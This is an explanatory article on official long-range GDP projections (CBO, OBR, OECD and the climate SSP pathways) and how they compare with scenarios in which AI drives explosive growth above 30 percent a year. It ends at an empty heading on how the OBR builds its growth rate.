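# Official long-range economic projections and scenarios of AI-driven explosive growth

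## Growth rates, projections and what counts as explosive growth

Governments and international bodies publish economic projections that run 30 to 75 years ahead. Climate researchers use them to estimate future emissions, budget offices to forecast public debt, and pension agencies to check whether contributions will cover promised benefits. Income grows by 1 to 3 percent a year in most of these projections. In a separate and much smaller literature, researchers ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human work could raise world economic growth to 30 percent a year or more, which they call explosive growth.

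Official projections and explosive growth imply very different levels of output over a long horizon. If world output is set at 1 in 2026, it reaches about 3 by 2100 at 1.5 percent annual growth, about 9 at 3 percent, and about 270 million at 30 percent. In the last case, the economy would produce as much as the world made in all of 2026 in a little over a tenth of a second. Even people who take explosive growth seriously don't expect it to last that long. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), which established the usual meaning of the term, describes growth speeding up for a while and eventually slowing again. The disagreement is therefore over whether the world will go through a period of such growth, when, and for how long.

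### The arithmetic of compounding

A quantity that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Output in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 years | 1.4 | 3 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.0 | 9 |
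| 4% | 18 years | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 9.8 | about 1,160 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 540 | about 270 million |

Small differences in annual growth add up to large ones over a lifetime. Most people wouldn't notice for a year or two if growth rose from 2 to 4 percent, but if it stayed there, the economy in 2100 would be about four times as big as it would be at 2 percent.

A short burst of growth can also raise output more than all the other years combined. Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2100, except for one decade at 30 percent. Output grows nearly 14-fold in that decade, about as much as it would in 89 years at 3 percent. By 2100 it is 49 times its 2026 level, compared with 4.3 times under steady 2 percent growth. Yet growth over the whole period averages only about 5.4 percent a year, so anyone who looks only at long-run averages could miss an explosive decade.

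### Total output and output per person

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the same measure for the whole world. Growth rates here are real, meaning adjusted for inflation.

Total GDP can grow because each person produces more or because there are more people, and some projections report total growth while others report growth per person. Total GDP matters for public debt because it is what the government taxes, while GDP per person matters for living standards. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the British fiscal watchdog, projects in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that total GDP will grow by 1.5 percent a year over the long term, down from 1.8 percent in its projection two years earlier. Most of the cut comes from a new population projection that shows almost no growth. Projected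 growth per person fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent.

Davidson explains that many economists split world growth into growth in income per person at the frontier (the countries with the highest technology and income), catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth. Frontier income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. Catch-up and population growth make world growth somewhat faster than that.

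Definitions of explosive growth use total world output rather than output per person. At 30 percent a year the difference hardly matters, because population growth accounts for at most one percentage point.

### Where growth comes from

Economists usually break growth down with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. The standard one is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, usually in hours, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that a given bundle of capital and labour yields. The exponent a measures how strongly output responds to capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital.

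With those values, doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it by only 23 percent, because the same workers now have twice the equipment and can make less use of each extra piece. For small changes the equation turns into a sum:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1 − a) × growth of L

This is growth accounting. Statisticians can count hours and estimate the capital stock, but they cannot observe A, so they compute its growth as whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. TFP growth therefore includes the effects of new technology, better management, a more skilled workforce (unless L already allows for skill) and measurement error.

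Subtracting labour growth from output growth gives the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour. Labour productivity rises with TFP and with capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked. If capital keeps pace with output over the long run, labour productivity grows at the TFP rate divided by (1 − a), so TFP growth of 1 percent a year yields productivity growth of about 1.4 percent. The OBR treats business and government investment more fully and gets a long-run rate of 1.5 percent from the same TFP growth.

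For output to grow by 30 percent a year while hours worked stay flat and capital keeps pace with output, TFP would have to rise by about 20 percent every year, some twenty times the OBR's assumption. It is hard to see what would produce such a rise. The alternative is faster growth in labour, L. In every official projection, L depends on the number of people of working age and the share of them in work, and investment cannot raise it quickly. If machines could do the work that L represents, firms could increase L by building more machines, and K and L could grow together.

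### Forecasts, projections, baselines and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a projection is about what would happen if certain assumptions held. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, makes this distinction in the glossary of its Sixth Assessment Report, where projections, unlike predictions, depend on assumptions "that may or may not be realised". It defines scenarios as plausible and internally consistent descriptions of how the future may develop, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

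A baseline is the path against which an analyst compares other paths. For budget offices, it is usually the path under current law or unchanged policy. Climate researchers use the word more loosely. Their baseline may exclude all climate policy or include only existing policies, and it can serve as a point of comparison even if nobody thinks it likely.

The OBR distinguishes its forecast, which runs to 2030-31, from its 50-year scenarios, which it says should "not be seen as forecasts". Josephs and Miles (2026), the OBR's two committee members, repeat "Not forecasts" at the start and end of their slides, *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does the equivalent job for the US Congress, uses the terms more loosely. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its baseline as showing the budget and the economy if current laws generally stay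 the same, but on the same page calls its 10-year and 30-year economic paths "forecasts". Swagel (2026), the CBO's director, refers to "baseline budget projections and economic forecast" in *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

The OBR gives two reasons for not calling its long-range projections forecasts, and only the second applies to growth. The first is that debt rises without limit in nearly all its scenarios, and some government would surely raise taxes or cut spending before it got that far. This is a good reason to disbelieve the debt path but not the growth rate, since productivity growth of 1.4 percent a year would not prompt a government to intervene. The second reason is uncertainty about all the assumptions, including those about growth. It therefore seems fair to read the growth rate in such a baseline as the OBR's tentative central judgement.

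A judgement about the most likely path gives little information about the extremes. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent, and someone who agreed could still reasonably publish a 2 percent baseline, because the most likely path would be the same. The average over all paths, however, would be much higher. If the single explosive decade described above has a 10 percent chance, with steady 2 percent growth otherwise, the expected index in 2100 is about 8.8, roughly double the baseline figure. Choosing a baseline, choosing the alternative scenarios and estimating how likely each path is are therefore separate judgements.

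### What counts as explosive

Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. The threshold is arbitrary, but it continues a pattern of tenfold increases. In the long-run estimates Davidson uses, annual world growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

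Taken literally, the definition includes some cases that nobody has in mind, such as recovery from a collapse. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and reconstruction brought it back to 95 the next year, growth in that year would be 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such recoveries by requiring output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They also define output as what statistical agencies would report, with new products included, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. This could matter a great deal, because an economy that changed beyond recognition in a few years would be very hard to measure, and two careful agencies might disagree about whether it had met the definition.

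Most of what people call an AI boom falls far short of this threshold. According to the OBR, British output per hour grew by about 3¾ percent a year between 1946 and 1973 and by about ½ percent a year after the financial crisis. A return to the post-war pace would transform the public finances, but it would add only about three percentage points to annual productivity growth. Davidson counts even a rise to 4 percent a year as part of the "standard story" of steady growth. China, the best-known case of rapid catch-up, grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, less than a third of the threshold.

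Current claims about AI span this whole range. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several of them into growth paths. In one, based on the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claims, world growth jumps from its trend of 2.07 percent to 15 percent in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028. In another, based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's, AI adds a total of about 1.25 percent to output over ten years, or 0.12 percent a year. This is a one-off gain in the level of output, so growth returns to its earlier rate after the ten years.

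The wide range of growth rates between official projections and explosive growth has received rather little attention. World growth of 10 percent a year would double output about every seven years and invalidate any pension projection now in use, yet it would not count as explosive on either definition. The threshold helps keep arguments clear, but growth just below it, at 29 percent, would still be a serious concern for planners.

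A forecast of explosive growth is also a weaker claim than a forecast of infinite output. Growth is steady if its percentage rate is constant and accelerating if that rate rises. In some models the rate rises so fast that output reaches infinity on a definite date. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this case with the equation dY/dt ∝ Y^c, where Y is output and c is greater than 1. If c = 2 and growth starts at 3 percent a year, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: about 17 years, then 8, then 4, then 2. These doubling times add up to about 33 years, when output becomes infinite. Growth reaches 30 percent a year after about 30 years, when the economy is only ten times its original size.

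Infinite output is impossible, so sceptics have reason to distrust models that predict it. Davidson replies that every model holds only within some range, and that in other models growth keeps rising without output becoming infinite at a finite date. This would happen if, for example, the growth rate rose by one percentage point every year. His reply answers the objection that an absurd endpoint discredits the whole path, but it doesn't establish where the range ends. A model that must break down before output becomes infinite might break down before annual growth reaches 30 percent.

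The AI in these scenarios does much more than make office workers faster. Davidson describes systems that rapidly automate a very wide range of tasks in production, research and putting new technology to use, and Erdil and Besiroglu assume AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) places the boundary at the point where human thinking is no longer essential to production, because until then its scarcity holds back growth, however good the AI becomes.

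## How climate scenarios project incomes to 2100

Warming this century depends partly on how much the world produces, so climate researchers need income projections to 2100. Many take them from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about population, income and society. Welch, who wants to replace the SSPs, calls them "perhaps the most influential economic policy analyses today" in *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)* (2024).

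### What the five pathways are for

Climate researchers designed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) around the difficulty of cutting emissions (mitigation) and of coping with the warming that happens anyway (adaptation). Each pathway describes a society that finds these tasks easy, hard or in between.

In SSP1 (Sustainability), cutting emissions and adapting to warming are both fairly easy, because clean technology advances quickly, countries cooperate and people use fewer natural resources. Both are hard in SSP3 (Fragmentation, now usually called Regional Rivalry), where trade shrinks, schooling stagnates and a fast-growing population stays poor. In SSP4 (Inequality), rich countries have the technology to cut emissions, but poor countries can't afford to adapt. In SSP5 (Conventional or Fossil-Fuelled Development), countries grow rich on coal, oil and gas, so they can pay for protection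 against warming but find it hard to cut emissions. SSP2 (Middle of the Road) continues recent trends.

None of the five pathways includes climate policy. Researchers add it afterwards by combining a pathway with a level of radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. In the IPCC's label SSP5-8.5, the forcing is 8.5. Researchers can then model the same society with and without strict climate policy to see what the policy costs and achieves. The pathways need to differ in ways that are useful for this purpose, but they don't need to be equally likely, and the IPCC declines to assign them probabilities.

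### From storyline to GDP path

Three teams supplied growth rates for the storylines, which describe futures of cooperation or rivalry without giving any. The teams were at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. IIASA recommends that users try all three sets of growth rates to see how much their results change.

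The OECD team's model, ENV-Growth, covers more than 175 countries. Dellink, in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, an early account of the model, gives its equations. The core is the production function from the previous section with one addition:

A × K^a × (h × L)^(1−a)

where h is human capital, a measure of how much schooling workers have had. For the first few years, the model follows the short-term forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. After that, each input follows its own rule.

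Demographers project the population by age, sex and education for each storyline. The model multiplies the number of people over 15 in each group by the share who take part in the labour market, subtracts the unemployed, and adds up the groups to get labour, L. Average years of schooling determine h. Only people count as labour, so a machine that did a person's job would enter the model as capital or, indirectly, as higher productivity.

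Five percent of the capital stock wears out each year, and investment adds to what remains. The share of GDP that a country invests moves slowly towards the level that would allow the highest consumption in the long run. More output allows more investment, and the added capital raises output further. This feedback weakens over time because extra capital adds less and less output when the number of workers doesn't keep up.

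Production also needs energy. Using it more efficiently raises output, but Dellink finds that this has only a moderate effect on growth compared with productivity, capital and population. Countries with oil and gas earn extra income until their reserves run down.

That leaves TFP. Each country has its own technology frontier, F, which is the TFP level it could reach given its institutions and regulation. Actual TFP moves towards it according to

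A(t) = A(t−1) × [F(t) / A(t−1)]^ρ

where ρ is the speed of convergence. Across the model's drivers, convergence speeds range from 1 to 5 percent a year. At 3 percent, a country with half its frontier productivity would see TFP grow by about 2.1 percent in the first year, and it would take about 23 years to close half the gap (in logarithms) if the frontier stood still. The frontier does move, however:

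ln F(t) = a country-specific constant + g × (t − t₀) + the effect of market regulation

The number g is the growth rate of the frontier, which is the same for all countries. The modellers choose it to fit each storyline, so it is high in SSP5, somewhat lower in SSP1 and low in SSP3. Once catch-up is complete and regulation has stopped changing, every country's TFP grows at g, whatever its convergence speed.

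ENV-Growth has no research sector, so nothing that happens in the model can change g. The frontier would advance at the same pace even if world output, and the money for laboratories, were fifty times larger. Income affects productivity only through trade, which depends partly on income and helps countries catch up faster. This changes ρ but not the frontier.

A modeller could set a higher g, but actual TFP growth would still rise slowly. Suppose g jumped from 1 to 20 percent a year, roughly the TFP growth that explosive growth would require if humans still supplied the labour. With ρ at 3 percent, actual TFP growth would be only about 6 percent after ten years and would take 23 years to get halfway to the new rate. Slow convergence makes sense for factories, skills and institutions. It is less obviously right for software that a firm can copy in an afternoon, though putting software to good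 use also takes time.

ENV-Growth is typical in these respects. It is an augmented Solow model, which extends Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. All three SSP teams used a model of this type, according to Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On growth projections in the shared socioeconomic pathways*. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed a decade of such studies and found that most combine a standard growth model, in which technological progress is set outside the model, with an assumption about catch-up.

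### How fast incomes grow

The last three columns below give average annual growth of GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 in the original OECD projections.

| Pathway | Frontier growth | Convergence speed | World | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 Sustainability | medium-high | high | about 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| SSP2 Middle of the Road | medium | medium | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
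| SSP3 Regional Rivalry | low | low | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| SSP4 Inequality | medium | medium, lower in poor countries | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| SSP5 Fossil-Fuelled Development | high | very high | 3.0% | 1.7% | 4.5% |

The country rates follow from income levels in Dellink's early version. The world rates follow from the 2100 incomes that Welch lists for the final version, such as $139,000 per person in SSP5 and $21,000 in SSP3, compared with about $9,500 in 2010. Incomes in the early version were slightly higher, rising 16-fold in SSP5. Welch's figure of $13,000 for SSP1 must be a misprint, since it would make that sustainable world poorer than the fragmented world of SSP3. The table's 2.4 percent for SSP1 is an estimate that assumes about the same total GDP as in SSP2 (it is slightly higher in Dellink), spread over 7 billion people instead of 9 billion.

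Income per person grows fastest in SSP5, by a wide margin, rising nearly 15-fold over ninety years. Total output growing at 30 percent a year would rise almost as much in a decade.

According to Liu and McKibbin, income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. In SSP5, which uses the highest setting for frontier growth, it grows by only 1.7 percent a year, partly because an ageing population means fewer workers per person. The fast world growth in SSP5 comes mostly from poorer countries catching up. India's income per person rises from 7 percent of the American level in 2010 to 87 percent in 2100, and Tanzania's from 3 to 90 percent. Because SSP5 assumes ordinary growth in the leading economies, it is of very little use for working out what would happen if their growth sped up.

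Catch-up growth also ends when a country has caught up. In SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5, emerging economies such as China and India grow quickly early in the century and then slow down. The faster they converge, the sooner their growth slows.

Some of the annual growth rates in Dellink's appendix look explosive because they are total increases divided by the number of years, without compounding. For 2010 to 2050 in SSP5, the appendix gives China 24.9 percent a year and Liberia 61.6 percent. The compound rates are about 6 and 8 percent.

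In 2024, the OECD team revised its projections in *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024), using new population and education data, new exchange rates and short-term forecasts to 2028. The team also improved the rule for investment, but kept the storylines and made no major change to the method. SSP5 is still the storyline that puts growth first. In the team's charts, world income growth stays below 6 percent a year through 2100 in all five updated pathways. Dollar incomes in the old and new versions aren't comparable because the team changed the price base. The team stresses that these are not official OECD projections.

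IIASA's team, which works with the Vienna University of Economics and Business, also revised its figures. Its slides, published by the climate-economy modelling consortium IAMC (2024), show lower average income per person in every scenario than in the 2013 version. Weaker growth in schooling is one of the main reasons.

### From income to emissions

Income enters the emissions estimate through an identity:

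emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × emissions per unit of energy

People, dollars and energy cancel out, so the equation holds by arithmetic. For modest changes, emissions grow at roughly the sum of the four terms' growth rates.

Welch uses a shorter version that merges the last two terms into emissions per dollar of GDP. In his data, world income per person rose from $9,300 in 1990 to $15,800 in 2020, about 1.8 percent a year. Carbon dioxide emissions per dollar fell from 0.53 to 0.32 kilograms, about 1.7 percent a year. These changes almost cancelled out, so emissions per person went from 5.0 to 5.1 tonnes.

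Given that balance, a small difference in income growth changes future emissions considerably. If emissions per dollar keep falling by 1.7 percent a year and income per person grows by 2 percent a year, emissions per person in 2100 will be 1.2 times their 2026 level. If income per person grows by 3 percent, they will be 2.5 times that level.

The identity doesn't determine whether a richer world would also cut emissions per unit of output faster. In SSP1, incomes grow faster than in SSP2, but emissions are fairly low because the storyline includes rapid progress in clean energy. Under explosive growth, emissions would depend almost entirely on the last two terms, which together would have to fall about as fast as output rose just to keep emissions flat.

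An integrated assessment model takes population and GDP as inputs and calculates the energy terms. For example, GCAM, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, still used the 2013 SSP release when PNNL's *Core Model Proposal #399* (2025) set out the switch to the 2024 version. A growth assumption can therefore stay in use for more than a decade, in models whose users may never have looked at it.

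### The OECD's own long-run scenarios

The OECD also publishes long-run scenarios every two to three years for governments, pension planners, actuaries and others. The latest edition, *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025), has a lot in common with ENV-Growth, which began as an extension of the method behind earlier editions. Productivity again converges over time, under revised rules. The OECD (2025) also extended the horizon to 2100, covered the whole world economy and included the effect of climate damage on output, which the SSP projections leave out.

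Growth slows in these scenarios. According to a digest of the OECD's *Global Long-Run Economic Scenarios* (2025), annual growth in the world's potential output per person falls from about 2 percent today to 1.25 percent by 2050. Total growth in the OECD and G20 countries falls from about 3 percent after the pandemic to 1.5 percent by 2060. China's potential growth drops below the American rate between 2040 and 2045 and below zero between 2070 and 2075. India grows faster than the United States throughout and becomes the largest economy in the mid-2060s.

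One would expect a model of this type to project a slowdown, because the workforce ages, the countries that were catching up get closer to the frontier, and nothing makes the frontier move faster in response. Liu and McKibbin report general agreement among other forecasters that world growth per person will keep slowing, and they list ageing, slower technical progress, weaker investment and stagnating education as the causes.

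The OECD's six scenarios vary the speed of the energy transition, how quickly the cost of cutting carbon falls, and how much damage warming does. These are sensible choices for a paper about climate policy, but they don't show how output would change if productivity growth at the frontier doubled or halved.

### Are the pathways plausible?

Welch objects to both the storylines and the numbers. He argues that committees chose the elements of the storylines without testing whether they belong together, and that few mainstream economists took part. He sees no reason why a world where emissions are easy to cut and adaptation is hard should be unequal. He also warns that a low-emission future would not be evidence for the SSP1 story, because a breakthrough in clean technology could lower emissions without any turn to sustainability.

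The warning about reading backwards seems right, but he is less careful about the links between storylines and emissions. He says the IPCC pairs the inequality storyline (SSP4) with a forcing of 7.0, but the IPCC summary he quotes pairs 7.0 with SSP3, and another of his tables lists SSP4 at 6.0.

Welch tests the pathways' income projections by treating the logarithm of world income per person as a random walk with drift, so each year it rises by a constant amount plus a random shock. Using data from about the last four decades, he gets a central forecast of roughly 2 percent annual growth to 2100, with a 99 percent range of 1.5 to 2.4 percent. Income growth in SSP5 (3.0 percent) and SSP3 (0.9 percent) falls well outside that range, but growth in SSP1 and SSP2 does not. His claim that all five pathways are implausible must therefore depend on how they combine income with population and technology.

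The range is so narrow because good and bad years average out. Welch's numbers imply that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Over 79 years, the standard deviation of the average is 1.6 divided by the square root of 79, or about 0.18 points, and 2.6 times that is just under half a point either way. This calculation takes the drift itself as known and fixed. A lasting change in the trend, such as the one that came with industrialisation, can't happen in it. Welch admits that he is probably too optimistic about stability and calls the estimates indicative. They are a fair test of whether SSP5 resembles recent history, but they can't test explosive growth, because the method rules it out at the start. (Other researchers have built probabilistic projections too, and their choice of historical data matters a great deal.)

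The usual reply to this criticism is that the storylines are not forecasts. Dellink describes the GDP paths as trend projections, "not predictions". Liu and McKibbin argue that long-range scenarios should lead to good decisions, whether or not the numbers turn out accurate. Welch objects that if likelihood doesn't matter, a scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance deserves as much attention as one with a 50 percent chance.

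The reply defends each pathway on its own, since SSP5 can be useful without being likely, but it doesn't support researchers who use the five together as the range of possible futures. Dellink himself writes that they "do not cover the full spectrum of plausible economic projections". So the absence of explosive growth from the SSPs doesn't show that it can't happen, and anyone who treats SSP5 as an upper limit is making a claim that Dellink did not.

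Buhaug and Vestby, by contrast, argue that the pathways' steady convergence without major disruptions does not match the history of developing countries. Their summary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), *Common climate impact assessments underestimate future vulnerability*, compares countries' growth between 1970 and 2014 with their income in 1970. On average, the poorest countries grew about as fast as the rich ones, but their growth rates varied much more.

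Dellink's data seem to contradict this. Inequality between countries, measured by a Gini coefficient on which 0 means perfect equality, fell from almost 0.8 in 1980 to 0.64 around 2010. Both findings can be right, because Dellink weights countries by population, which gives rapid growth in China and India a large effect, while Buhaug and Vestby count every country equally. In SSP5, the fastest official pathway, the coefficient falls to 0.11 by 2100, which would require nearly all poor countries to grow rapidly, as a few large ones have. Even without AI, the pathway thus depends on an assumption that history only partly supports.

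### AI in the updated scenarios

The updated SSP figures are the natural starting point for scenarios in the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report, and IIASA describes its May 2025 version as input for new runs of integrated assessment models. Dellink and colleagues cite population changes, volatile resource prices, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as reasons for the update. IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025) lists better models, the pandemic and other geopolitical events. Neither list includes AI, and no pathway has a storyline in which machines replace most human labour.

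This may partly reflect the order of work. In *Updated Demographic and Economic Projections for Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, Riahi, Dellink and colleagues (2023) planned to update the numbers first, then revise the storylines, and then add or replace pathways. An AI storyline would belong to the later stages. It would also need a different growth model, or at least a different way of setting g and L, because people remain the only source of labour in ENV-Growth even if frontier growth is faster.

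Liu and McKibbin do consider AI in their own projections to 2050, which use a different model. They expect productivity growth in advanced economies to slow and suggest that AI could offset the slowdown. That would keep growth closer to its historical rate, well within the range the SSPs cover.

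## How budget forecasters project growth over 30 to 75 years

Budget offices and pension agencies need growth projections because tax revenue rises roughly with GDP, while the cost of pensions and health care depends heavily on the number of old people. Faster growth therefore makes promised benefits easier to pay for. The agencies' models resemble those behind the climate scenarios, and their forecasters also choose the rate of technological progress themselves. Unlike the SSP teams, the American and British budget offices now make some allowance for AI.

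### How CBO builds its growth rate

CBO starts with potential output, the most that the American economy can sustainably produce. Betz (2025) explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast* that CBO uses one model to project potential output and another to project actual output, which differs from potential during booms and recessions. The difference matters a lot for next year's budget, but over thirty years the booms and recessions roughly cancel out, so a long-range projection depends almost entirely on potential output.

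The main inputs to the Solow-type model of potential output are the potential labour force, capital services, and potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector. The potential labour force is the number of people who would have or want jobs if the economy were running at its sustainable maximum. Capital services are what buildings, machines and software contribute in a year, rather than their purchase price. A server that a firm replaces after five years has to earn back its price much faster than an office block, so a dollar of servers provides more services per year than a dollar of offices.

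The nonfarm business sector makes up about 75 percent of the economy, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Most of the rest is government, non-profit organisations and housing, where statisticians have trouble measuring productivity.

As of July 2025, Betz reports, CBO projected long-run TFP growth from a weighted average of past growth over 25 years, then added the effects of any policy or economic change that differed significantly from the experience of those years. For example, CBO estimates that an extra dollar of public infrastructure raises annual potential GDP by 12.4 cents on average. On that basis, $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034 if the government cut other spending to pay for it, and by 0.05 percent if it borrowed the money. CBO also adjusts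 for immigration. More scientists and engineers increase innovation, an effect that builds slowly over ten years, while an influx of younger and less educated workers lowers average productivity for about five years.

A 25-year average responds slowly to changes in growth. If every year counted equally, one year of 5 percent TFP growth instead of 1 percent would raise the average by only 0.16 percentage points. Even a year at 20 percent, the rate that explosive growth would require with human labour, would raise it by less than 0.8 points. CBO can still project a boom by adding an adjustment when it thinks the past is a poor guide, but it would have to decide to do so and choose the size of the adjustment.

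In the resulting projection, TFP in the nonfarm business sector grows by an average of 1.1 percent a year over the next 30 years. Real GDP grows by an average of 1.7 percent a year over the same period and by 1.5 percent at the end, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against rising public debt.

TFP growth of 1.1 percent in three quarters of the economy directly adds about 0.8 percent a year to GDP. If investment keeps pace, the extra capital brings that to about 1.2 percent. The remaining half a point, roughly, of projected GDP growth has to come from a larger workforce and the other sectors.

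CBO expects the labour force to contribute much less to economic growth than it used to. Swagel's testimony splits the growth of potential GDP into growth of the labour force and growth of output per worker. Between 1991 and 2001, potential GDP grew by 3.4 percent a year, with 1.4 points coming from the labour force and 2.0 from output per worker. For 2031 to 2036, CBO projects growth of 1.8 percent a year, with 0.4 points from the labour force and 1.4 from output per worker. Slower labour force growth therefore explains more of the slowdown than slower productivity growth does. The projected growth in output per worker is slightly higher than the 1.3 percent a year recorded from 2008 to 2025.

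### What CBO credits to AI

CBO's projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual TFP growth from AI over the coming decade. Fortune (2026) reports that this will raise output in 2036 to 1 percent above what it would have been without AI. The two numbers are consistent because ten years of an extra 0.1 points raises TFP in the nonfarm business sector by 1 percent, which adds about 0.75 percent to GDP, and the investment that higher productivity attracts can account for the rest.

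A gain of 1 percent is large compared with CBO's usual adjustments, at about eight times what the agency expects from half a trillion dollars of infrastructure spending. It would also roughly offset one revision to CBO's population projections, which now show 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans by 2035 than they did a year earlier, as Fortune also reports. That reduction is a little over 1 percent of the working-age population, and in the standard production function it would lower output by somewhat less than 1 percent. CBO calls AI an "offsetting factor" to the slower growth of the labour force.

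In a passage quoted by Quartz, CBO explains that the effect is modest because new technologies "typically take years to integrate into business processes", which makes their effects gradual. The same passage attributes the efficiency gains to generative AI applications "currently in production". Read literally, the passage describes an estimate of what happens as businesses adopt today's products. That is a sensible estimate to make, since there is at least some evidence on how firms use these products. But it leaves out what more capable systems might do later in the decade, which is what the dispute about explosive growth is mostly about.

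AI also raises the capital stock. CBO projects that business investment will grow by 3.9 percent in 2026, driven by spending on generative AI and by new tax incentives. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that investment will keep growing faster than potential GDP throughout the ten years. In CBO's model, then, AI adds to technology and capital but not to labour, which still includes only people.

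Dynan and colleagues point out that CBO hasn't published an AI figure for the years after 2036. The 30-year average of 1.1 percent could include an AI effect that continues, fades or grows, and outsiders can't tell which. The boost of 0.1 percentage points a year would add about 3 percent to output by 2056 if it lasted all thirty years, or about 1 percent if it stopped after ten. Either gain is small next to the other uncertainties in a 30-year projection, but the lack of detail about AI may matter more in the later decades than in the first.

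Recent data don't settle whether CBO's adjustment is too small. American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent in the four quarters to early 2026, well above CBO's long-run rate. However, firms can raise measured productivity for a while by working their existing staff and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series that removes this effect, and Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that it rose by just 0.07 percent over the same four quarters. A forecaster relying on the first figure would raise the long-run assumption and one relying on the second might lower it, but a single year of data is too little to justify either change.

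The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, compared with the 1.8 percent that CBO projects through 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The 1.2-point gap is twelve times CBO's adjustment for AI and would make the economy about 12 percent larger after ten years.

### CBO's high and low variants

CBO aims to put its projections "in the middle of the range of likely outcomes" (CBO 2026). For the next decade, it also estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP (which includes inflation) will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the remaining third splits evenly between the two sides, the chance of growth above 5.1 percent is about one in six. The published range doesn't show how that chance is distributed above 5.1 percent, so it could include a small probability of very fast growth or practically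 none.

For the longer run, CBO has published alternative scenarios instead of probabilities. *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025) contains eight, six of which change the economic assumptions. CBO's standard test for technology raises or lowers annual TFP growth by 0.5 percentage points.

Dynan and colleagues calculate that in the faster case, an extra 0.5 percentage points in three quarters of the economy directly adds 0.38 points to GDP growth. With the extra investment that follows, GDP is about 5 percent above the baseline after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty. This is an extra 0.5 percent a year, about a quarter of which comes from the extra investment.

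The slower case has roughly the opposite effect of the faster one. In an earlier edition that ran to 2054, output in the slower case ended about 14 percent below the baseline, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Income per person was $17,400 lower in the slow case and $20,800 higher in the fast one. Debt also changes a great deal in both cases, even though neither growth rate would be unusual for the past century.

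CBO doesn't always include favorable scenarios alongside unfavorable ones. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, its ten-year sensitivity analysis for 2026, has four economic scenarios, all with larger deficits than the baseline. That makes sense for an analysis meant to warn Congress about risks, but it doesn't help lawmakers plan for an AI boom.

Dynan and colleagues, including former CBO director Elmendorf, assume larger productivity gains from AI than CBO does. Three of their four AI scenarios add 0.5 points to TFP growth, on top of what CBO already includes. The fourth adds a full point, nearly doubling TFP growth to 2.1 percent a year. In that scenario, unemployment also rises by 2 percentage points, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital. They assume that extra capital makes up for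 the lost workers, which is a step towards the substitution that explosive growth depends on. Yet GDP growth rises only to about 2.7 percent a year. After thirty years, output is about a third higher than in CBO's projection, a gain that would take a little over a year at 30 percent annual growth.

They assign no probabilities to these scenarios and describe them as illustrations of effects that have drawn scholarly and public attention. The fourth indicates what a careful fiscal analysis currently includes as a drastic case, but it would be unfair to treat it as their estimate of the most that AI could do.

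### How the OBR builds its growth rate

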